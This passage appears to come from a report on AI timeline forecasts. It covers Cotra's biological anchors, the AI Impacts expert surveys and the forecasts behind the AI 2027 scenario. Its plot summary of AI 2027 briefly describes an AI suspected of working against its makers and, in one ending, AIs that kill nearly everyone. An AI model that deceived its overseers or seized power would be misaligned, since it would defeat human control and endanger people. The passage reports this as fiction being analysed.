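A 2022 DeepMind result known as Chinchilla exposed another weakness. It showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data, and that a better balance gives a more capable model for the same computation. In Cotra's framework, this improvement moved the date later, because she set the model's size by comparison with the brain and then estimated how much data a model of that size needs, and Chinchilla raised that amount. Commenters on her 2022 update found this odd, and one replied that it makes sense only if evolution trained the brain close to optimally. A forecaster who started from a target level of performance would have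 moved the date earlier.

The largest known error in the report was its estimate of algorithmic progress, which did not depend on biology. In the hand calculation, the medium horizon anchor becomes affordable in 2039 instead of 2044 if the computation needed halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown measured. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), written during a later dispute over what the 2050 median had meant, found that Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware were about right but her rate of algorithmic progress was far too slow. It also quotes her remark that she had researched that input least. Nobody has trained a model that meets Cotra's definition, so it is still unknown whether the anchors themselves are the right size.

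Yudkowsky offered no distribution of his own to compare with Cotra's. He wrote that he too would love to know the timelines, but that the answer would come only right before the end, and perhaps not even then.

### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky on 23 December 2021 in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He called the method the biggest input to his thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. He argued that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will be developed, and a tighter link between computation and final forecasts than the report claims.

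He answered sceptics more generally in another 2021 post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised, but valued the method for the limits it puts on reasonable forecasts. He wrote that it does not pick out the most likely year, and that AI could come much sooner than it suggests.

The evolution anchor is an example of such a limit. A project that can afford as much computation as all of evolution used should be able to find something as capable as a brain by searching for it, as evolution did. The year when that much computation becomes affordable is then a rough latest date. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this because evolution also needed a world for its creatures to live in. Simulating a rich enough world would take far more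 computation than storing text or running an Atari game, the kind of training environment the other anchors assume. If that world needs a lot of computation and the estimate leaves it out, the latest date is too early.

Part of Karnofsky's point was already in the report. Cotra asked when a certain amount of computation would become affordable. She considered one route to transformative AI, training a single very large model. Epoch AI notes that this route relies so heavily on brute force that its date could serve as a "soft upper bound" on the date by any route. Cotra also listed ways her forecasting model would mislead.

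But the report gives little reason to read the 2050 median as a limit. Cotra published it as the date by which the odds were even. In her 2022 update she wrote that the model's figures had been close to her all-things-considered probabilities when she finished it. She also thought the model overstated the chance of early arrival, whereas Karnofsky stressed that AI could come much sooner. His summary for lay readers had presented the research as a forecast of one number, and the method as the best available "best guess estimate". Someone who took 2050 as the expected date had not misread these sources.

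### The August 2022 update

Cotra published new probabilities on 2 August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She now gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

The median moved ten years earlier, but the larger change was in the near term. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, while the chance by 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%. Cotra calculated that the change for 2036 was a threefold increase in the odds. She thought, in effect, that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

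She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for the milestone. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of machine learning research. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up their field tenfold would cut that to one. The old milestone would then follow soon after the new one, so Cotra saw little reason to wait for it. The 2050 and 2040 dates therefore refer to slightly different events, and the 2040 event is easier to reach.

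The lower bar also led Cotra to put more weight on short horizon lengths. She had expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would take long and expensive training. A system that only speeds up AI research might not need that ability, because it could write code, a task with plentiful examples and quick feedback. For the same reason, she added an anchor for a language model simply scaled up to about the size of a brain.

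Several other reasons concerned the trends. The 2020 model had only extended past rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, but investment in research might speed up that progress, and AI might do some of the research itself. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, though it might have stalled, and models had done better on several benchmarks than forecasters expected. Cotra also found that she had underestimated the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the hand calculation, that correction alone makes the date for each anchor two and a half to four years earlier.

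Cotra saw the Chinchilla scaling results and the lack of commercial uses for language models as reasons for a later date. She had expected more personal assistants and more enthusiasm for coding tools by 2022. Overall, she judged these reasons much weaker than those for an earlier date.

She acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A big revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to move too little. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

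Cotra had published several points on the curve, which let commenters on the post test the new forecast by working out the chance it implied for each year. She had also mentioned a 10% chance by about 2026, which left only 5% for the following four years and 20% for the six after that. She conceded that the 10% looked a bit high, and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. Others objected that the rate fell from almost 4% a year in 2036–2040 to 1% a year in the 2040s. She answered that spending on AI could not keep growing so fast. If tens of billions of dollars had not produced transformative AI by then, she argued, further increases would be hard to pay for, and progress would slow.

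Her own title contained no year, but the next day Zach Stein-Perlman shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022). He told readers that her median was now 2040 and recommended the full post. Yonatan Cale suggested in a comment that he add the word "median" and "~15% probability by 2030", so that readers would not get the impression that "we're ok until 2040". Stein-Perlman replied but did not change the title.

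## Expert surveys since 2022: 2059, 2047 and 2042

AI Impacts released the results of its second survey of machine learning researchers on 3 August 2022, the day after Cotra moved her median to 2040. The headline year was 2059. AI Impacts has repeated the survey twice with almost the same questions, and the headline year moved first to 2047 and then to 2042.

### Four rounds of one survey

Between June and August 2022, the survey team wrote to recent authors at the two conferences it had used in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It received 738 replies, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in October 2025 to defend its method. In the questionnaire's introduction, AI Impacts told respondents that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainty, asked only for their "current best guesses", and estimated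 that the form would take about 15 minutes.

The third round was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. The survey drew on six publication venues instead of the original two and took place in October 2023, within a year of the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A fourth round followed in December 2024. Its results appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

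Every round kept the two milestones from 2016: high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The average of the respondents' fitted curves reached 50% in these years:

| Answers collected | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
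| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first announced as 2059) | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 10% dates moved much less. For high-level machine intelligence, the average curve reached 10% in 2029 in the 2022 round and in 2027 in the 2023 round. For full automation of labour, the 10% date was 2036 in the 2016 round and 2037 in the 2023 round, so it moved one year later while the 50% date moved 22 years earlier.

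The 2022 survey has two headline years, 2059 as published and 2060 as revised. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the year differs because the team changed its code slightly and cleaned its data better between surveys. Their abstract's "13 years earlier" counts from 2060, so a reader who starts from 2059 will get 12.

A different survey of researchers, conducted in late 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022), also found a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Its definition was easier to meet because it accepted machines that could do "almost every" task people can do now.

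### Two answers seventy years apart

The answers on the two milestones contradict each other, as they did in 2016. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked whether the researchers really expected the world to have machines that do everything better than people and then leave them unused for several generations.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, though they list several possibilities. If respondents had the same event in mind both times, the wording alone moved their answers by about seventy years. But the questions also differ in other ways.

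One possible explanation for the gap is that only the questions about high-level machine intelligence tell respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who expect a war or a long stagnation might have allowed for it only in their answers about occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the curve for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the curve for tasks is already past 50%. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to think it at least 60% likely within 28 years. Some may be that pessimistic, but 60% seems high for the average answer.

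Respondents may also have thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mostly mental, though the survey contains some evidence against this. Before giving a date for full automation, they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical" with 91 answers, followed by scientific jobs with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56 and managers with 49. Healthcare involves manual work, but building and repair trades are not among the five most common categories.

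Respondents may also have read "full automation" as meaning that employers had adopted the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Question order might matter too, since respondents first gave dates for automating four specific jobs. Nobody has yet separated these possible causes by changing one feature of the questions at a time.

Readers mostly see only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 paper. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six gave only the one for high-level machine intelligence and one gave both. This is a small sample of academic writing, but most newspapers made the same choice in 2017. The abstract no longer explains this, because the one for the 2023 round gives the 10% and 50% years for both milestones.

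Adamczewski concluded that printing the two results side by side does not work, because people will remember only one and choose the one that suits them. He proposed pooling the answers to both questions with equal weight. He also used the median of the respondents' curves instead of their average, though he reports very low confidence in that choice. The pooled curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

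### How far apart the researchers are

The raw answers show how little a single year can represent. Adamczewski's tables for the 2023 round give the middle 70% of answers about high-level machine intelligence:

| Question | 15% of answers at or below | Median answer | 85% of answers at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
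| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Among people who named years, the middle 70% of answers put an even chance anywhere from 2030 to 2073. The table also shows that, as in earlier surveys, answers depended on how the question was asked. The median answer put an even chance 20 years away among people who named years and 40 years away among those who gave probabilities. The published 2047 date combines the two groups' averaged curves, which reach an even chance after 17 and 34 years.

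Respondents disagree more about full automation of labour. Adamczewski found that their probabilities for 2080 and for 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The averaged curve passes 50% in the 2110s largely because it combines these two groups. The sceptics' low probabilities also keep the average from reaching 80% until 2843. Averaging the years themselves would be worse, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years.

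Part of this spread may come from how the questions were worded. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", since the same person could apparently have given a very different date if asked differently.

Researchers seem slightly more aware of the disagreement than in 2016, when more than half thought they differed "not much" from the typical colleague about the date. In 2023, 44% chose "not much" and 46% chose "a moderate amount".

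Adamczewski asks writers not to reduce the survey to the year of the 50% chance, and suggests giving two points on the curve with the range of opinion at each. The middle half of experts put the chance that automation will be feasible at 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. For writers with room for only one sentence, he offers "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That is better than one year, but it leaves out the 40% of the probability that lies outside those dates, half of it before 2048.

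AI Impacts published his reanalysis and recommended it to readers in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Grace gives similar guidance in the FAQ, where she calls experts' predictions inconsistent across wordings. She says people should treat them as "rough estimates" that give more reason to study the question urgently than to act on the exact numbers.

### What a move of thirteen years amounts to

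The forecast date fell from 2060 to 2047 within fourteen months, but individual researchers' dates were spread over more than four decades, so it is unclear whether the drop reflects a real change of opinion.

The average forecasts moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys under both ways of asking. A survey with thousands of respondents measures its average precisely, even when individuals disagree. Even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers. Grace and colleagues found that the 48-year drop for full automation among people who named years was statistically significant. They also found that adding four new venues had no notable effect on the mix of opinions.

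The thirteen-year move is smaller than it sounds when measured in probability. In the 2023 round, the average curve for high-level machine intelligence reached 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A lognormal curve with a median wait of 24 years and a sigma of 1.4 runs close to all four points (10%, 22%, 50% and 82%) and gives a 62% chance of arrival by 2060. A year earlier, researchers had given 50% for that date. The probability therefore rose by about 12 percentage points, and the odds rose by a factor of about 1.6. By comparison, Cotra had tripled her odds for 2036 over two years.

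The date moves so far because the average probability curve is nearly flat in the middle. It combines people who expect the milestone soon with people who expect it in a century, so it gains only about one percentage point a year around 2050. Each extra point of probability therefore brings the headline year forward by about a year. If a forecaster with a narrow distribution raised her probabilities by the same amount, her median might move by only a few months.

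Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, which left less room for a large shift. AI Impacts wrote in its summary that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped "1-5 decades". That range covers the 13-year and 48-year changes but not the two-year change in the 10% date.

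None of these comparisons follows the same people over time. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their combined 50% date had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. The team reported that this shift was not statistically significant, probably because the group was small. A shift of this size can be noise in a small sample, and the 2023 shift toward earlier dates is more credible only because that survey had many more respondents.

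Non-response probably made the date a little too late. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to reply, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest.

### Old answers in new headlines

Surveys take a long time to reach print, and the publication date can then be mistaken for the date of the answers. The 2023 round came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in 2025. The journal abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, opens with the words "In October 2023". But Vijai Robotics Tech Pulse (2025), a personal blog, introduced it in October 2025 as a survey "released this month". The post reports the 50% probability for 2047 under the heading "Human-Level AI May Arrive Decades Earlier Than Expected", although the change it describes was 13 years. By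 then the 2047 figure was two years old, and AI Impacts already had the answers from the following round, which Grace's FAQ that month listed as "coming soon".

Professional coverage was sometimes more careful with the dates than with other results. In TIME, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers' views "vary widely", which is true of the timing, but added that they all agreed on the need to prioritise safety research. The paper reports that 70% wanted it prioritised more.

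The answers from December 2024 were published in September 2026. The team had sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of the six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reported the results in October 2026 as a newly published survey, in an article that opened with recent warnings from AI company staff. According to its standfirst, half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or loss of power, and they expect machine intelligence sooner. The standfirst is in the present tense, although the researchers had answered 22 months earlier, before *AI 2027* came out.

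The article is more careful than the standfirst. It gives the month of the fieldwork in its second paragraph, reports the 2098 date for occupations soon after the 2042 date for tasks, and notes in a methods box that the data were more than 18 months old. It also reports the team's warning that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Its summary that the horizon had shrunk "from 45 years to 18" is still easy to misread, because the 18 years start in 2024 and a reader counting from the article's publication date would arrive at 2044.

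The 2042 date is hard to update from other sources, as a more recent poll shows. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median respondent expected it by about 2031. But the sample was small, and the survey's definition of AGI was easier to meet, requiring the level of a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The share of respondents who think AGI exists or is at most two years away also isn't the group's probability of that, since each of them may be anything from barely convinced to certain.

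### A 2050 that depends on a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a separate panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with members of the public. In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, a figure unrelated to Cotra's 2050. The experts gave that year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median probability for that was 80%.

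The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" turns a 40% chance into an even one by dropping the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 50%. The published figures don't give that year, but they limit it if the yearly chance does not rise after 2050. The remaining 50 points of conditional probability are then spread over the fifty years to 2100, with at least one point in each of the first years, so the curve gains the missing 12.5 points by about 2062 at the latest. The panel's even-odds date is therefore probably in the 2050s or early 2060s.

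The 40% is itself approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians from two questions, and the expert in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other. Three invented panelists show the problem:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

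Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own chances is 30%. If A and B swapped their answers in the middle column, the last column would read 12%, 40% and 86%, and multiplying the medians would give exactly the right answer. The method works when the people who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner. That is plausible for real experts, but we would need their individual answers to confirm it.

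The institute has already corrected how it reported one result from the panel. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, but the institute first reported their answer as the probability that the scenario would come true. A critic who writes as titotal objected. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's forum post about the panel, the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario. An expert who is sure of that share is also sure that most panelists won't choose it, so the 23% can't be read as the scenario's probability.

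On the AGI question, the experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. An expert could believe that AGI will arrive but doubt that the panel will ever agree that it has.

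## How 2027 became the title of AI 2027, 2024 to April 2025

The year in the title of *AI 2027* came from one person, Daniel Kokotajlo, while the survey dates were averages of answers from hundreds or thousands of researchers. His median date for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario began, and the story followed it. By the time the scenario came out on 3 April 2025, he had moved his median to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

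### The story and the people who wrote it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story in dated chapters about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents are clumsy assistants. By early 2026 they help the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. In 2027 AI takes over the company's coding, China steals its best model, and each generation of AI builds a better one until, at the end of the year, the newest is far better than any human at every cognitive task. An employee leaks evidence that the AI may be working against its makers, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In one, the race with China goes on, and in 2030 the AIs, which by then run the economy, kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, and its AIs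 stay loyal to the humans who control them.

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, then set up the AI Futures Project. He wrote the scenario there with Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; and Romeo Dean, who specialises in AI chips. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote their drafts as a volunteer, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits him with the fun parts of the text.

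In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that told the story of AI year by year up to 2026 and held up well. He had promised a sequel, so a story about 2027 was the natural next instalment regardless of his median, which in early 2024 also happened to be 2027.

### Two medians that moved towards each other

The AI Futures Project later put together a history of the two men's medians for AGI from old posts, survey answers and forecasting sites:

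| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

The medians for 2018 and early 2020 are guesses, because Kokotajlo had recorded only a 30% and then a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 entry comes from his remark that he gave a 50% chance to "the point of no return" by 2030, and the April 2025 entry was originally his median for an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. These events are close to AGI but not identical to it, so a move of a year or two in the table may partly reflect a change of milestone. The twenty-year fall during 2020 is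 too large to be explained by such a change.

Lifland started with later dates. In 2021 his were roughly those Holden Karnofsky had published, and he discounted early forecasts because he thought people who go into AI safety are selected for expecting AI soon. In July 2022 he admitted he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and moved his forecast ten years earlier. By mid-2024 his forecast was 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

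Over the following winter, the forecasting models that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were building to publish alongside the scenario moved Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates in opposite directions. Early versions gave dates sooner than Lifland expected, and he moved from 2035 to 2032. Kokotajlo was convinced by their argument about the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real work, and in February 2025 it was his main reason for moving from 2027 to 2028. He suspected that he was open to the argument only because making AI models bigger had recently been bringing smaller gains.

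### Why the story stayed in 2027

The scenario was nearly finished by February 2025. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland says he wrote most of the first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later. The team had a complete draft in December 2024 and spent the next months editing it in response to feedback. Kokotajlo changed his median midway through this editing.

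Some parts of the scenario, such as Dean's figures for computing power, could change a little without affecting the plot. Moving AI's takeover of coding to 2028 or 2029, or doubling the time from there to superintelligence, would have meant rewriting much of the story, and the team mostly left those dates alone. Lifland says the timing forecasts, which he finished late, mainly explained the team's reasoning. They helped the team space out the milestones, but nobody ran the model and then wrote a story to fit the year it gave.

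Lifland has explained that the scenario, including its year, was supposed to represent the view of Kokotajlo, the lead author, because he thought it better to give one person the final say than to design by committee. The authors had few strong disagreements, and the others found 2027 plausible enough to be happy to help. In hindsight, Lifland thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for dates between his own and Kokotajlo's.

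Putting the year in the title was a separate decision, which the team made with a survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", named after his 2021 post. His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". By then discussions had persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the year. He has since said that only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027". The third choice left out the year, but its proposed web address included 2027.

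The survey researchers calculated distributions, which abstracts and headlines then reduced to a single year. AI 2027 used a year that its authors picked before the published distribution existed, first in the story and then in the title.

### The forecast published with the scenario

That distribution appeared on the scenario's website on the same day. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the superhuman coder, which arrives in early 2027 in the story, and gave these medians, with 80% intervals in brackets:

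| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch (three forecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Every all-things-considered median in the bottom row is later than 2027, though every interval includes that year. The model outputs assume no catastrophe, slowdown or serious break in supply chains. The all-things-considered medians are all later than those outputs, Lifland's by two or three years.

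The first model extends a trend that the research organisation METR had measured. In March 2025 the best public AI had an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, and the two forecasters judged that this task length was doubling about every four and a half months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks of ten working years on METR's scale, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Starting from 15 minutes, that is about 16 doublings for Lifland and ten for Jurkovic. Both then added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

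The answer depends heavily on whether the doublings keep their pace. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they would, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that they would slow down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. With every other input at its median, a calculation by hand gives these dates:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | mid-2031 | early 2029 |
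| Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last | mid-2028 | late 2027 |

In the second row, even an endless series of doublings takes only 45 months in total. The AI could then handle tasks of any length by the end of 2028, so it hardly matters how long a task the coder has to manage. The published model also includes the help that AI gives to AI research, which the hand calculation leaves out. This brings the dates forward again, and both medians fall in 2027.

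The second model, which Lifland trusted significantly more, starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. A curve fitted to past scores suggested that AI would match the best humans on it sometime in 2026. The forecasters listed seven gaps between doing well on that test and doing the real job, such as coping with very large codebases or working from a vague description with no automatic tests. They estimated how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. The medians for the seven gaps add up to 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch.

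Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the difference later that spring. The largest disagreement was over work without ready-made feedback, where his group expected 18 months and the other two forecasters expected 4.5 months on average. AI systems learn to code from human raters or from tests that a program can run. Schwarz argued that if a job takes a person six months, it is hard to see how a company could produce or check training examples of it in much less time. His group also expected the cost of running AI to fall more slowly.

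Schwarz also pointed out that the forecast's headline chart showed the models' results without adjustments for what the models leave out. FutureSearch's median was January 2032 on the chart but November 2033 with the adjustments. According to the caption, every forecast gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder in 2027. A reader who looked only at the chart therefore saw more probability on 2027 than the forecasters gave it.

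### How solid the modal year was

The team defended the title by calling 2027 the most likely year. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that every model-based forecast had 2027 as "one of the most likely years" for the superhuman coder, and a month later Lifland listed the modal years from his own versions of the models, before and after correcting them:

| Lifland's model | Median | Modal year |
|---|---|---|
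| Time horizon, April 2025 | August 2027 | 2026 |
| Time horizon, corrected in May | February 2029 | 2027 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2027 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, corrected in May | March 2030 | 2027 and 2028 about equal |

In April, one of his two models gave 2026 as the most likely year. The corrections moved his medians later by 18 and 15 months, while the modal year moved by one year in the first model and about half a year in the second. Someone who followed only the mode would have seen little change. In the first model, the correction moved the modal year to 2027, the year in the title.

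The forecast peaks early partly because the benchmarks-and-gaps model assumes that growth in computing power halves from 2029, since companies could not keep raising their spending so fast, and that growth in the number of researchers slows from about 2028. If the coder has not arrived by then, the remaining steps take longer, so the forecast has a hump before 2029 and a long tail after it.

Soon after AI 2027 was published, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted that the forecasts for AGI on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, also peaked in 2027 or right at its end, with medians in 2031. He warned that AGI and a superhuman coder are different milestones, so the match is rough.

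Lifland's modal years are for the superhuman coder only, but AGI and superintelligence also arrive in 2027 in the scenario. He himself forecast AGI about a year after the coder. In the interview he said that basically the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it, for AI to automate nearly all human work. No table published with the scenario gives the distribution behind that statement.

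### "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated"

Alexander announced the scenario in an Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In it he asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had shifted to 2028 since the previous summer. The team kept the story around 2027 because that was still his modal prediction, and "because it would be annoying to change". Others, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that about one future in five would go at least that quickly. He called the team's overall timeline "3-5 year", which from April 2025 means 2028 to 2030.

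The opening lines of the website's introduction, which a reader called Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead described the scenario as "our best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. A scenario can be both a best guess and an 80th-percentile fast scenario, because the most likely year in a right-skewed forecast comes early. But most people would take "best guess" to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI around 2027, while someone who had read only Alexander would think they expected it to take longer.

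The published intervals allow a rough check of "one in five". The project's tabletop exercise, a role-playing game based on the scenario, starts in April 2027 with a company that has just built a superhuman coder, so the question is how much probability each forecaster put on that happening by the end of March. The figures below assume that each all-things-considered forecast is a lognormal curve starting in April 2025, with the 10% date in the middle of the first year of the interval and the median in the middle of its year (November 2033 for FutureSearch):

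| | Coder by the end of March 2027 | Coder by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 26% | 41% |
| Lifland | 19% | 28% |
| FutureSearch | 8% | 14% |

These estimates could be off by as much as ten points because the forecast gives only calendar years. Lifland's 19% fits Alexander's description well. By FutureSearch's forecast, the story has closer to a one-in-twelve chance. Kokotajlo's view set the date, but he published no interval for the coder with the scenario.

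### Is the likeliest year a fair title?

The plainest objection in later discussions was that the story should have been set between Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2031. One critic asked Lifland why they hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030. Choosing the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous" to the critic, who also thought it was bad strategy. The general public would have found 2030 just as startling, and once 2027 had passed, people would say that the tech crowd is always wrong and miss the point of the scenario.

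Lifland replied that using the mode seemed fine to him as long as the year lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about using it. On the estimates above, 2027 falls within that range for Lifland and Jurkovic and just outside it for FutureSearch, who were not authors of the story. But for Lifland's coder forecast, the range runs from 2027 to about 2040, so this test can't show that 2027 was a better choice than 2030. The history of the draft explains why 2027 was chosen.

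The second half of the test, openness, is harder to judge. On the day of publication, Alexander gave the shift in Kokotajlo's median, the reason for keeping the year, and a percentile. The story also linked to the forecast with its intervals. Yet more people see a title than a supplement, and the AI Futures Project later conceded that it had not reported its medians very prominently.

Another defender compared the scenario to a project estimate. A sensible person might say a job will take six months, because something usually goes wrong, but write a step-by-step plan that takes four, because each step has a normal length and nobody knows in advance which one will overrun. The plan is more useful to a colleague who wants to find fault with the reasoning. On this view, 2027 is the plan's date, and 2028 or 2031 includes a buffer for delays. The critic answered that if delays are normal, "roughly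 as expected" means 2028 to 2031, and 2027 is the date if everything goes right.

The disagreement seems to lie in that exchange. The most likely path is a reasonable choice for setting out a chain of events so that others can dispute particular steps, and its date is a by-product. In a title, though, the date is the first thing people learn, and often the only thing. The year 2027 works much better as a date in the *AI 2027* scenario than in its title.

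An early year could also serve as a warning, since it can be prudent to tell people that a danger might come much sooner than they think, even when the chance is under one half. Lifland said he gave this some weight but was not sure it had decided anything, and that how well the title would spread was not an explicit consideration. Oliver Habryka, whose company Lightcone built the website, argued that people who believe AI could come that soon should say so loudly, partly so that they can stand corrected if it doesn't.

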